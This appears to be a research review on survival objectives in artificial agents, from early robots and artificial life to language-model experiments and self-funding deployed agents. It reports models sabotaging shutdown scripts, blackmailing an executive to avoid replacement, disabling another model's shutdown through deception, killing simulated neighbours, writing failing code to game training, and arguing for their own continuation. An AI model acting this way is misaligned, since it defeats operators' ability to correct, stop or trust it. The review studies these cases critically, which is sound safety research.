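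Walter's tortoises receive no reward and learn nothing about their batteries. He arranged the parts so that a low battery changes the robot's steering, and the result looks purposeful. Yaeger credits these machines with suggesting the approach behind Polyworld, which was to connect simple senses to simple movements and see what behaviour results. A tortoise would do nothing to stop someone from switching it off, though a person watching it return to its hutch might well conclude that it wanted to stay alive.

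In 1962 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda described an imaginary robot, the fungus-eater, that mines uranium on a distant planet and runs on the fungus growing there. Its purpose is to collect as much uranium as possible, so it eats only to keep mining. If a piece of fungus powers ten steps of work and each step yields one gram of ore, the fungus is worth up to ten grams early in the mission and nothing on the last step. The fungus-eater preserves itself instrumentally, like the cleaning robot that paced itself, and has no reason to keep running once the mining is over.

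In their Cyber Rodent project, described in 2005, Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe built small wheeled robots that searched for battery packs to recharge themselves and exchanged copies of their programs through infrared ports. Recharging stood in for an animal's need to survive, and exchanging programs for reproduction. Doya and Uchibe wanted to study where rewards come from in animals and robots, so they combined reinforcement learning within a robot's lifetime with evolution across generations.

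The Cyber Rodents had most of the features that make a survival objective worrying in principle. They had real batteries, learned from experience and could pass on copies of their programs. They were safe in practice because they could do little more than drive around an enclosure and send each other short programs, and a researcher could pick one up.

### Rewarding a steady internal state

Walter wired his tortoises to recharge, whereas an agent trained with homeostatic reward learns how to meet its needs. Keramati and Gutkin represent an animal's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable the body regulates, such as energy or temperature. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, a neuroscience paper that extends their theory, explains that drive is the distance from this point to the set point. As before, the agent's reward equals the drop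 in its drive.

The single-battery example given earlier leaves out how needs interact. Suppose a robot's battery is 30 points below its target and its motor is 40 points too hot. If drive is measured as the straight-line distance from both targets, the robot's drive is √(30² + 40²) = 50. If it recharges fully while the motor stays hot, its drive falls to 40 and it earns a reward of 10. A robot with a cool motor would earn 30 for the same charge. The value of charging therefore depends on the robot's other needs.

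Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable has a simple core. Each drive after the first enters the return twice, once with a minus sign as the end of one step, and once with a plus sign and an extra factor γ as the start of the next. With D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the later drives, collecting the terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

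The agent can't change D₀, so it maximises its return by keeping all its later drives as low as possible, with nearer ones counting more.

The formula also limits how much the agent can lose by being switched off. A drive can't be negative, so the return from any moment onwards is at most the drive at that moment. If shutdown ends the rewards, a robot with a drive of 30 loses at most 30 points, however long its horizon. A robot that expects to run out of power would gain from shutdown, because it would avoid the later losses. But if the agent gets a constant reward for each step it stays alive, the loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Some researchers have therefore proposed target values as a safety measure.

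The limit holds only if the learner treats shutdown as an end to all reward. If the designer counts a switched-off robot as one with an empty battery, shutdown raises the drive and lowers the robot's reward. The robot then has an incentive to avoid shutdown even when its needs are met.

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, by Yoshida and colleagues (2024), combines homeostatic rewards with deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns the policy. The agent's observations and rewards depend on its body as well as its surroundings. Homeostatic rewards had mostly been used to explain behaviour over short periods, but Yoshida and colleagues modelled how animals manage their diet over long ones. This model of feeding can help explain how an agent balances its needs, but the agent learns nothing about a person who might want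 to stop it.

### Avoiding surprise

According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, Keramati and Gutkin used active inference to explain why an animal has one set point and not another. In this theory, organisms act to make what they sense less surprising. For example, a person's body temperature is nearly always close to 37°C, so a reading of 41°C is both surprising and dangerous.

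In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training method. Their agent builds a statistical model of what it observes and learns to seek observations to which the model assigns a high probability. It has no set points and gets no reward for surviving. A standard measure of surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to an observation. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has 4.6. The agent's observations change as its behaviour changes, so training alternates between updating the model and improving the policy.

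Such an agent could do nothing in a world where nothing happened, so Berseth and colleagues used environments that keep disrupting it. In Tetris, blocks keep falling and pile up unless the player completes rows, which then disappear. Clearing rows keeps returning the board to similar states, whereas neglected blocks pile up in ever-changing arrangements. Without any task-specific reward, the agents learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, keep a humanoid from falling, and escape from enemies in a maze.

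Like Li and colleagues' hopping robots, Berseth and colleagues' agents learned to survive although nobody rewarded survival. The robots survived because they avoided situations missing from their recordings, and the agents because they avoided unpredictable ones. In both cases, staying alive served the training objective in that particular environment. If dying quickly had been the most predictable course, an agent that minimised surprise would have had no reason to avoid it.

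This makes it hard to say how such an agent would treat an off switch. An operator who interrupts it at irregular times would surprise it, so the agent might learn to avoid operators. But if its sensors went blank at shutdown and the learning rule kept scoring the blank readings, being switched off would soon be the most predictable state, and the agent might seek it. If the episode simply ended, an agent rewarded with log p, which is never positive, could do better by ending it early, like Jena and colleagues' agents with a constant negative reward. The tasks that Berseth and colleagues used had falling blocks and hostile characters but no operator, so they don't show whether an agent would avoid shutdown or seek it.

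### Who gets stopped, and who can tell

Artificial life has produced many systems that persist in ways nobody planned, but in very few was a person's decision to stop the system part of the environment it adapted to. A Polyworld creature can see another creature approaching and sense its own failing health, but it receives no information about Yaeger, who created Polyworld, or about the computer it runs on.

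Even if it had, stopping a simulation wouldn't have taught it anything. When a researcher shuts down a whole run, every line of descent ends at once, whatever its members were doing. Selection can favour avoiding shutdown only when some agents get stopped and others don't, and their behaviour affects which ones. Ofria's rule met both conditions at every mutation, which explains why programs adapted to it. AI developers often create these conditions too, when they try several versions of an agent, retire the ones they dislike and build on the rest. This is usually a good way to get better agents, but if they judge an agent only by its behaviour in a recognisable test, they may also be selecting for agents that behave well only in such tests.

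Evolution in Avida had no foresight and depended on chance mutations to produce programs that passed Ofria's test. The Avida programs are therefore a poor guide to how quickly such behaviour might appear in an agent that can reason about tests.

Ray worried that self-copying programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might become viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. He therefore ran them only on a simulated computer, where each program was data to the real machine, as harmless as the text in a word processor. The people running Tierra could always stop it, however good its programs became at surviving, because the programs could not reach the real computer's controls. An agent that runs commands on a real computer lacks this protection unless its developers add it.

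## Experiments with language models under survival pressure

Unlike Tierra's programs, an agent built on a language model may both know what an off switch is and be able to reach it.

A few researchers have trained a model on something like a survival objective. Others have placed ordinary models in simulated worlds where they can starve, or told them to shut down halfway through a task. Only the training experiments test a survival objective directly, but the others show which existing tendencies such an objective would add to.

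### Training a model to gain storage

Dodgson and colleagues built the storage-seeking system of *Survival is the Only Reward* on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They reasoned that data lasts longer the more backups it has, and that storage limits the number of backups, so storage can play the part for an agent that food plays for an animal. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model writes code to explore a sandbox of simulated, networked computers.
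2. It lists strategies for gaining space there.
3. It writes code to carry out one of the strategies. If its code fails, here or in step 1, the model sees the error message and gets three attempts to fix it.
4. The software measures how much usable space the agent gained. If it gained any, the software keeps every prompt and response from that run as training examples.
5. Once there are 4,500 examples, the researchers add 500 general ones, so that the model doesn't forget its other skills, and fine-tune the original model to imitate them all. The new version starts again at step 1.

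Dodgson and colleagues did this with three copies of the model and followed each through 13 versions. They treated the copies identically up to version 5 and then trained each on a different selection of past data. The lineage they named Terese learned from all the data it had collected, Miri only from its three most recent datasets, and Katalin from its three best. They tested every version in three runs of 100 attempts each. The table gives the average percentage of the available storage that the agent gained, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

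| Version | Terese | Miri | Katalin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 ± 1.4 | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 4.3 ± 0.4 |
| 2 | 10.9 ± 0.9 | 2.8 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 3.2 |
| 5 | 12.8 ± 2.8 | 6.2 ± 2.0 | 8.9 ± 1.2 |
| 9 | 12.8 ± 1.3 | 11.3 ± 12.9 | 11.5 ± 3.9 |
| 11 | 13.7 ± 1.6 | 8.3 ± 1.9 | 10.5 ± 2.7 |
| 13 | 16.6 ± 0.9 | 9.0 ± 1.9 | 5.7 ± 1.3 |

Terese and Miri clearly got better at gaining storage. Terese's skill also carried over to a Windows-based system, where version 13 gained 15.7 per cent of the space, compared with 3.6 per cent for the original model.

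The experiment is much weaker evidence about which data to keep, because each rule was tested on only one lineage. Dodgson and colleagues consider Miri their breakthrough, since its last version gained more than half as much storage as Terese's after training on a quarter of the data. But Miri was already gaining about half as much as Terese at version 5, when the two had trained on equal amounts. Terese pulled ahead in the first round, which seems due more to luck than to its rule for keeping data.

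Katalin's collapse is also hard to interpret. Dodgson and colleagues blame it on choosing data for peak performance, but they describe the choice in two ways. In the text, they write that Katalin learned from the three datasets with the highest percentage of code that ran successfully, but in a heading and a formula they give the criterion as storage gained. Judging by the figures from the training runs, the datasets they list for each version fit the code criterion up to version 9 and neither criterion after that.

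### Whether storage can be gamed

Dodgson and colleagues claim that their design makes it impossible to optimise for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. They argue that any strategy that exploited the reward without helping the agent persist would use up the resource it depended on.

But storage is only a stand-in for survival. The agent could in principle fill the space it gained with backups, but the researchers decided which version ran next, and they ran all three lineages for 13 versions regardless of how much space each gained. Katalin continued even after its gains fell by almost half between versions 11 and 12. Agents sometimes made the sandbox unusable, and the software then generated a new one, unlike in nature, where an animal that wrecks its habitat doesn't get a replacement.

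The model also didn't have to discover what selection favoured, because its system prompt already included an instruction to free up space. Fine-tuning could have made it better at following that instruction. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened or the model learned to gain storage for its own sake. An agent that was following the instruction might stop if its operator changed the instruction, while one that had learned to gain storage for its own sake might not.

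The debugging turns provide the best evidence against the claim. Terese's code worked at the first attempt 55 per cent of the time in version 3 but never from version 6 onwards, though most of it still ran eventually. Dodgson and colleagues conclude that the models learned to write failing code on purpose, because the error messages were informative and the extra turns gave them more chances to explore. They consider this sophisticated learning.

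A simpler explanation is that the software keeps every exchange from a successful run, including the failed attempts, and gives them all equal credit. A run without errors supplies three training examples, while a run that uses every correction supplies nine. Runs with failing code are therefore overrepresented in the training data, and a model trained to imitate that data would write failing code more often even if it learned nothing from the errors. Under either explanation, a quirk of the software shaped the agent's behaviour in a way nobody had intended to reward. The habit may also be less fixed than it looks, because in separate test runs Terese's version 11 got its code right first time in 35 per cent of cases (±18 points).

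In the sandbox, gaining space sometimes required potentially destructive code that commercial models normally refuse to write. Dodgson and colleagues included this challenge partly to see how long the model would take to unlearn its refusals, but they don't report the answer. If training a model to gain storage weakens its refusals, it might also weaken other safety behaviors, including its willingness to stop on request.

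Dodgson and colleagues didn't test that willingness. The sandbox had no operator, and they didn't compare how the first and last versions respond to an order to shut down. They showed that a language model can get better at a self-maintenance objective, but not whether it becomes harder to switch off as it improves.

### Agents that can starve

Sugarscape is a simulation from 1996 in which simple agents compete for sugar on a grid. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a similar world in which eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control the agents. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, and it gains 50 when it reaches a food source. It dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

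Nobody had trained these models to survive, and the prompt gave them no goal. When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami see this as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. However, the prompt listed reproduction among the available actions and identified each agent's parent and descendants, which is a strong hint to reproduce.

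To test scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o killed its neighbour in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are not small models, never attacked.

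They then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50 to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. The drop could equally mean that the model had been acting out a story about starvation and switched to a different one when the prompt changed. The rates and their standard deviations also fit a very small sample of six trials per condition, with GPT-4o going from five attacks to one. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

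In another test, the researchers told each agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When there was a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the only route crossed poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, even though the prompt included a warning that they would die soon after stepping on the poison.

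An agent that stayed out of the poison disobeyed an instruction, apparently to stay alive, and people worry that agents will resist shutdown for the same reason. But the agent may also have doubted that it would survive long enough to reach the treasure, in which case entering the poison would have failed the task too. The danger came from the landscape, not a person, and operators usually want an agent to avoid hazards on the way to a goal. So the test shows that some 2025 models put their simulated survival above an instruction, but not that they would resist the person giving it.

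### Threats to replace the model

Other researchers have made their tests more like a real shutdown by telling the model that someone intends to replace it. Chin reviews a 2025 study by Anthropic that gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Several models tried to blackmail him. Anthropic hadn't seen such behaviour in ordinary use, and it had deliberately closed off less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal in the experiment. An instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

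*Survive at All Costs* (2026) compares the same agent with and without a threat to its survival. Agents that did their tasks properly under normal conditions sometimes acted harmfully under threat. The paper links this behaviour to a "persona vector", a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with a character trait, in this case self-preservation. It suggests that developers could monitor and suppress this pattern. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, present the most direct conflict, in which a model must choose between its own survival and avoiding harm to people.

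These tests have trouble separating self-preservation from other reasons to object to a replacement, such as the disruption an upgrade can cause. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by swapping roles. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes the test as asking a model whether a company should upgrade its software, once as the system already in use and once as the candidate to replace it. If the model invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, a general dislike of upgrades can't explain its answers. However, the test only measures bias in the model's judgement, and a model with this bias may still accept being replaced when told to.

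Models also protect systems other than themselves. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to save the other model, using methods that included deception and disabling the shutdown. Their own survival wasn't at stake, so a drive to keep themselves running doesn't explain their behavior. When a model resists its own shutdown, then, the resistance alone isn't strong evidence that it is protecting itself in particular.

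### Survival games that measure skill

Some newer benchmarks use "survival" in a quite different sense. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts language-model agents in a shared online world where their characters need food and rest, and scores the agents on survival, fighting, building and crafting. Most agents reliably managed the basics of survival and crafting, but they differed much more in combat. In *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents explored Minecraft for 30 game days and passed on what they learned. Sharing knowledge, together with memory and reflection, reduced deaths without changing the underlying model's parameters.

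A good score in these games means that an agent can find food and avoid monsters. Death isn't permanent in either game. In Yuan and colleagues' version of Minecraft, a character that dies keeps its belongings, and in ASIWorld a defeated character can return to the dungeon and continue a fight it had started. Neither game has an operator who might shut an agent down for good. The games are relevant to whether an agent could resist shutdown, since that takes planning over many steps, but they don't measure whether it would try.

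### Shutting a model down in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment on shutdown comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the machine down. The model could let the script run and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the script and carry on.

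In the first trials, according to Chin, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't tell it to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did. Schlatter and colleagues later extended the experiment to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete the task, at rates of up to 97 per cent even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules, than in the user's message.

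That maximum is not typical. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some systems resist shutdown from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist it when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. A model disabling a script to finish its maths problems is evidence for the first claim but little evidence for the second.

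Palisade Research has since repeated the test with a physical robot and reports that the model controlling it also sometimes resisted shutdown. It reports that in simulated trials, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced this resistance but did not eliminate it.

### Survival or unclear instructions

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda recreated Palisade's experiment to find out why the models resisted shutdown. The user had told the model to finish the maths problems and to accept shutdown, and it couldn't do both. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, then changed one part of the experiment at a time.

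A run counted as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the problem that triggered the shutdown. By this strict standard, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when its instructions contained no warning, although many of the actions that failed it were harmless, such as submitting its answers early. When the user told Gemini in advance to accept a shutdown, compliance rose to 84 per cent. In every remaining failure, Gemini mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress in its reasoning. When the user added that accepting shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, compliance rose to 100 per cent.

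The researchers then told Gemini that it would also be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which should provoke resistance if anything does, but it still complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs under the same instructions. Zero failures in 1,000 runs means the true failure rate is very likely below 0.3 per cent for that exact prompt, though it could be much higher for another.

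In a control experiment, they restored the original instructions, without the clarification, but asked each model to shut down only after it had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an agent with a single task gains nothing from resisting shutdown once it has finished. An agent rewarded for every step would still have had a reason to resist.

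Schlatter and colleagues also blame the incomplete task, so the two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. But OpenAI's reasoning models often disabled the shutdown script even when Palisade Research clearly told them that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Chin puts Grok 4's rate at about 90 per cent under similarly strong wording. The Google DeepMind team confirmed in their own test that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs, which they take as further evidence that small changes in phrasing drive the results.

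Models resisted shutdown more when Palisade told them that they would never run again. This result does suggest a preference for survival, because a drive to finish the maths problems shouldn't depend on what happens afterwards. The Google DeepMind team accept that the results are consistent with a mild preference for self-preservation, but they think the environment is too noisy to measure one.

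A commenter on their post argued that they had missed the point, because the models do reason that staying on would help them reach their goals and so far just care more about following explicit instructions. The commenter said that adding an instruction suppresses one harmful shortcut but leaves the reasoning behind it intact, and that developers can't list every such shortcut in a prompt. In reply, one of the team distinguished between a model inferring that being shut down now would stop it from finishing its current task and a model having a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the inference alone was enough to explain everything they had seen. The commenter answered that no general tendency was needed, because a model that thinks harder will notice that the same inference applies to nearly every task.

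They agree about what the models did but not about what will happen as training changes. If training on longer tasks makes the narrow inference more frequent and more persuasive, the commenter's worry becomes more serious, even if no model values survival for its own sake.

### Tests on newer models

These experiments all used one artificial set-up, which models may recognise as a test. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) vary the setting in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through, insert a request to shut down, and ask a model what it would do next. They also give the model a tool for checking whether the request carries the operator's digital signature, so that it can tell a real order from a forgery.

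The study tested seven models on 150 recordings, making six different requests at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. A hundred of the recordings came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the other fifty came from real developers' conversations with a coding assistant. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on the developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate in any setting, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, while Claude Fable 5's rate never exceeded 0.1 per cent.

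These rates are far lower than Palisade's, but the two studies measure different things. Biyani and colleagues set a low bar for resistance by counting any model that keeps working, and they don't give it a shutdown script to tamper with. In most failures on the benchmark tests, the model just issued its next command.

When Biyani and colleagues ran the tests without the signature check, failures on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from zero to 23 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Caution about unsigned messages is reasonable because anyone might have written them. To demonstrate the risk, the researchers hid shutdown requests in files that the agent had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, also stopped for 26 of 32 planted ones, whereas Qwen stopped for none. A test that only rewards stopping can therefore favour a model that obeys shutdown requests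 from anyone.

Unclear instructions don't explain all the remaining failures. One request clearly told the model to stop now and not to continue with the task, but Qwen still failed to comply with it in 18 per cent of the tests based on developers' sessions. In those sessions, about 61 per cent of all failures came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine.

Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons that models gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, the models expressed doubts about the request in 39 per cent of the failures and said that the task came first in 22 per cent. In many failures they gave no reason, including about half of those on SWE-bench. A wish to keep running was not among the reasons listed separately, though a mixed category of other reasons covered between 8 and 17 per cent. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a stated reason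 may not be the real cause.

The timing of the failures offers a clue to their cause that doesn't rely on the models' own statements. An agent whose goal is to finish a task loses more by stopping when it is nearly done, while one whose goal is to keep running loses the same at any point. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, and remarks about being nearly finished became more common. On Terminal-Bench, failures fell towards the end, largely because Qwen treated the request as suspicious less often. Neither pattern seems to fit a steady preference for staying on.

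### Where the behaviour comes from

Masumori and Ikegami attribute their agents' behaviour to human writing. The need to survive shapes how people describe their decisions, and a model trained to predict their words picks up the same patterns. This would explain why starving agents behave in recognisable ways without being trained to survive, and perhaps why models protect each other, since human stories are full of loyalty as well as self-preservation.

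Fine-tuning experiments support part of this explanation, because they change the training text and measure the effect. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on written answers that described its continued operation as worth preserving. For example, the model learned to respond to a question about whether it was alive by saying that it wasn't biologically alive, but that shutting it down would lose unfinished work and everything it had learned about its users. They then tested the model in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for self-preservation.

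The model argued for its own continuation most strongly after training on answers that explained, in the first person, why continuing mattered. Answers that recommended continuing on purely practical grounds had less effect. In one conversation, the model was staffing a university help desk during a change of systems. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that the university keep the model available. The judge gave this 8 out of 10, although the model neither refused nor deceived anyone. Training on text had led the model to argue for its own survival, which is a weaker form of resistance than disabling an off switch.

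Training on some kinds of text can also reduce harmful behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy reproduced an experiment in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, learned to answer from a philosophy of impermanence. They then tested it in scenarios where it could commit murder or copy itself out of its developer's control. The original model did so in roughly 40 to 46 per cent of cases and the retrained one in 2 or 3 per cent. However, in a related run, further training on ordinary questions brought the rate back up to 41 per cent. Chin describes a similar result from Anthropic, which cut the blackmail rate in one of its tests from 65 to 19 per cent by training a model on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI.

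Role-play is a closely related explanation, since models learn roles from human text. A model told that it is starving may write what a starving character would do. The effect of Masumori and Ikegami's one-sentence change is consistent with this, and so is Gemini's reasoning in the Google DeepMind experiments. Among the runs where the user had warned Gemini about the shutdown and it didn't comply at once, 89 per cent included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. This weakens the case for a survival drive but is only partly reassuring, because an agent with real tools can do damage while playing a role, particularly if its designers have told it that its job is to survive.

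A drive to complete the task explains more of the evidence from the shutdown tests than either role-play or the influence of human text. If models have this drive, they should comply with shutdown once they have finished the task, which they did, and their reasoning should mention unfinished work. The drive can't explain why Gemini and GPT-4o agents attack their neighbours in a world where nobody gave them a task.

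These experiments don't show where the drive to complete tasks comes from. As Chin reports, Palisade's researchers suspect reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems. This training mostly rewards the right final answer, so it may also reinforce getting around obstacles, including instructions. None of these studies tested this by changing the reward and then measuring shutdown resistance. The closest evidence is older and comes from questionnaires rather than observed actions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, which found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine the reward.

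If Palisade's suspicion is right, a survival objective would be a particularly bad reward to add. The models in the Google DeepMind control experiment shut down without resisting because they had finished their work. An agent whose task is to keep running, or to keep gaining storage, never finishes, so every shutdown would interrupt its task.

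## Deployed agents that must earn their running costs

In 2026, several developers put agents online that must pay for their own computing and stop running when their money runs out. These agents have the open-ended task of staying in business.

### A balance that runs down

In each of these systems, software calls a language model in a loop. On each turn, the software shows the model the agent's situation, recent history and remaining balance, carries out the action the model chooses, and deducts the cost of the call. The agent has tools for earning more money, such as email, a website or a cryptocurrency wallet. When the balance reaches zero, the loop stops and the agent either ends or goes dormant.

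An agent that has B dollars, spends c dollars a day and earns a smaller amount, e dollars a day, runs out of money after B/(c − e) days. With $600 and costs of $30 a day, an agent that earns nothing lasts 20 days. Earning $10 a day would extend that to 30 days, and halving its costs instead would extend it to 40. So when customers are scarce, an agent may last longest by doing very little, like the simulated humanoid that stood still.

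The balance is only a number in the prompt that determines when the agent must stop. Silver and Sutton list profit among their possible grounded rewards, but here it is not a reward in the reinforcement learning sense, because no learning rule adjusts the model when the balance rises. These agents therefore show how ordinary language models behave when told they must earn their running costs, but not what training on survival would do.

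### Automaton

The developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton on 17 February 2026. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he claimed to have built the first AI that earns its existence, improves itself and replicates without a human.

The project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, explains how it works. On its first run, an automaton creates a wallet on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and signs up for a paid cloud service. It then follows a "genesis prompt", an initial instruction written by its human creator. It can run commands on a Linux machine, register web domains, make payments and edit its own code. Its balance puts it in one of four states:

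- Normal: it uses a leading model and has all its abilities.
- Low compute: it switches to a cheaper model and drops tasks that aren't essential.
- Critical: it uses as little computing as it can while looking for any source of revenue.
- Dead: its balance is zero and it stops.

A successful automaton can also copy itself. It rents another virtual machine, puts money in a new wallet, writes a genesis prompt for the copy and starts it. According to the documentation, selection pressure decides which lineages survive. If automatons made enough money, this would be selection by persistence, much as in Tierra, and a survival objective could emerge without anyone training a model on one. How often an automaton can copy itself depends on its profit. If starting a copy costs $100, an automaton that clears $5 a day can start one every 20 days, but one that runs at a loss can't fund a copy from its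 earnings.

Conway Research gives no figures for earnings or for the number of copies, and nobody seems to have published an independent audit. Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway's cloud service, reported a balance of about $7.61 in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post about its first 230 hours of running. That isn't evidence of profit, because the money could have come from its creator, whose tools include a command for adding funds. An outsider could check some of this, since each automaton registers its wallet on a public blockchain, but couldn't tell from the payment records alone whether a payer was a customer or the creator using another wallet.

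Every automaton carries three rules that it can't edit and must pass on to its copies. First, it must never harm anyone, even to survive. Second, it must earn its living through honest work and accept death rather than break the first rule. Third, it must not deceive anyone, though it doesn't have to obey strangers. These rules restrict how an automaton may earn money. Its creator has the right to audit it, but no rule gives the creator a right to shut it down or requires the automaton to obey an order to stop. An automaton that openly rented a server elsewhere to avoid being switched off would arguably break none of the rules. Conway Research also doesn't report testing whether automatons follow the rules when they are nearly out of money and looking for any revenue.

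Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen two days after the announcement. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. He argued that a longer distance currently produces slop instead of solving people's problems, and that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, it will raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity. Pplware says he worried about giving AI something like a survival instinct, but the posts ForkLog quotes are about how far people are from the decisions.

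An agent that pays its running costs from its earnings gets some feedback from people, because customers can refuse to pay. But people who aren't customers, including those the agent merely annoys, have no such influence.

Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that Buterin also criticised these supposedly sovereign agents for running on models owned by centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That dependence is useful for safety, because a model provider can cut an agent off however much money it has. But automatons already change models to save money and might do the same if one provider blocked them, so a single provider can't be relied on to shut them down.

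### OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of deployed agents that must earn their running costs. The team includes Masumori and Ikegami, who ran the Sugarscape study in which some models attacked their neighbours when food ran out. The team wanted to see what agents would do to keep running in the real world.

The researchers deployed six agents, each organised around its own persistence instead of an assigned task. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B, a small model that the researchers hosted themselves. Each model call reduced the agent's energy budget, and the researchers treated running out as death. They set a fixed starting balance of $600.

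The first agent, sami, initially spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The software woke it every five minutes, including dozens of times a night, at a few cents each time, until the researchers lengthened the interval.

Earning money was harder still. *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026) reported no revenue after four days. The agent had submitted four pieces of code in the hope of $375 in bounties, but the repository offering them had disappeared. In a later post by samiopenlife, *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, one blogging platform had banned the agent's account, another had suspended it, and a marketplace for AI agents had rejected all its bids. The totals in that post's title come to $30 a day in costs and about 63 cents a day in earnings. At those rates, an agent with $600 would last about ten hours longer than one that earned nothing.

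None of the six agents earned enough to keep running before the starting balance ran out. From 9 May, Masumori and colleagues kept them running with a basic income of $15 a day. They attribute the failure partly to the agents' software, which wasn't yet good enough for sustained self-directed work, and partly to an internet that requires phone numbers and proof of being human. They add that a model can be good at solving a problem it is given but much worse at finding the problems it needs to solve to survive.

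On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays, enough to cover eight hours of its running costs at $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any assigned task, so sami's earlier $50 may have come from an assigned task.

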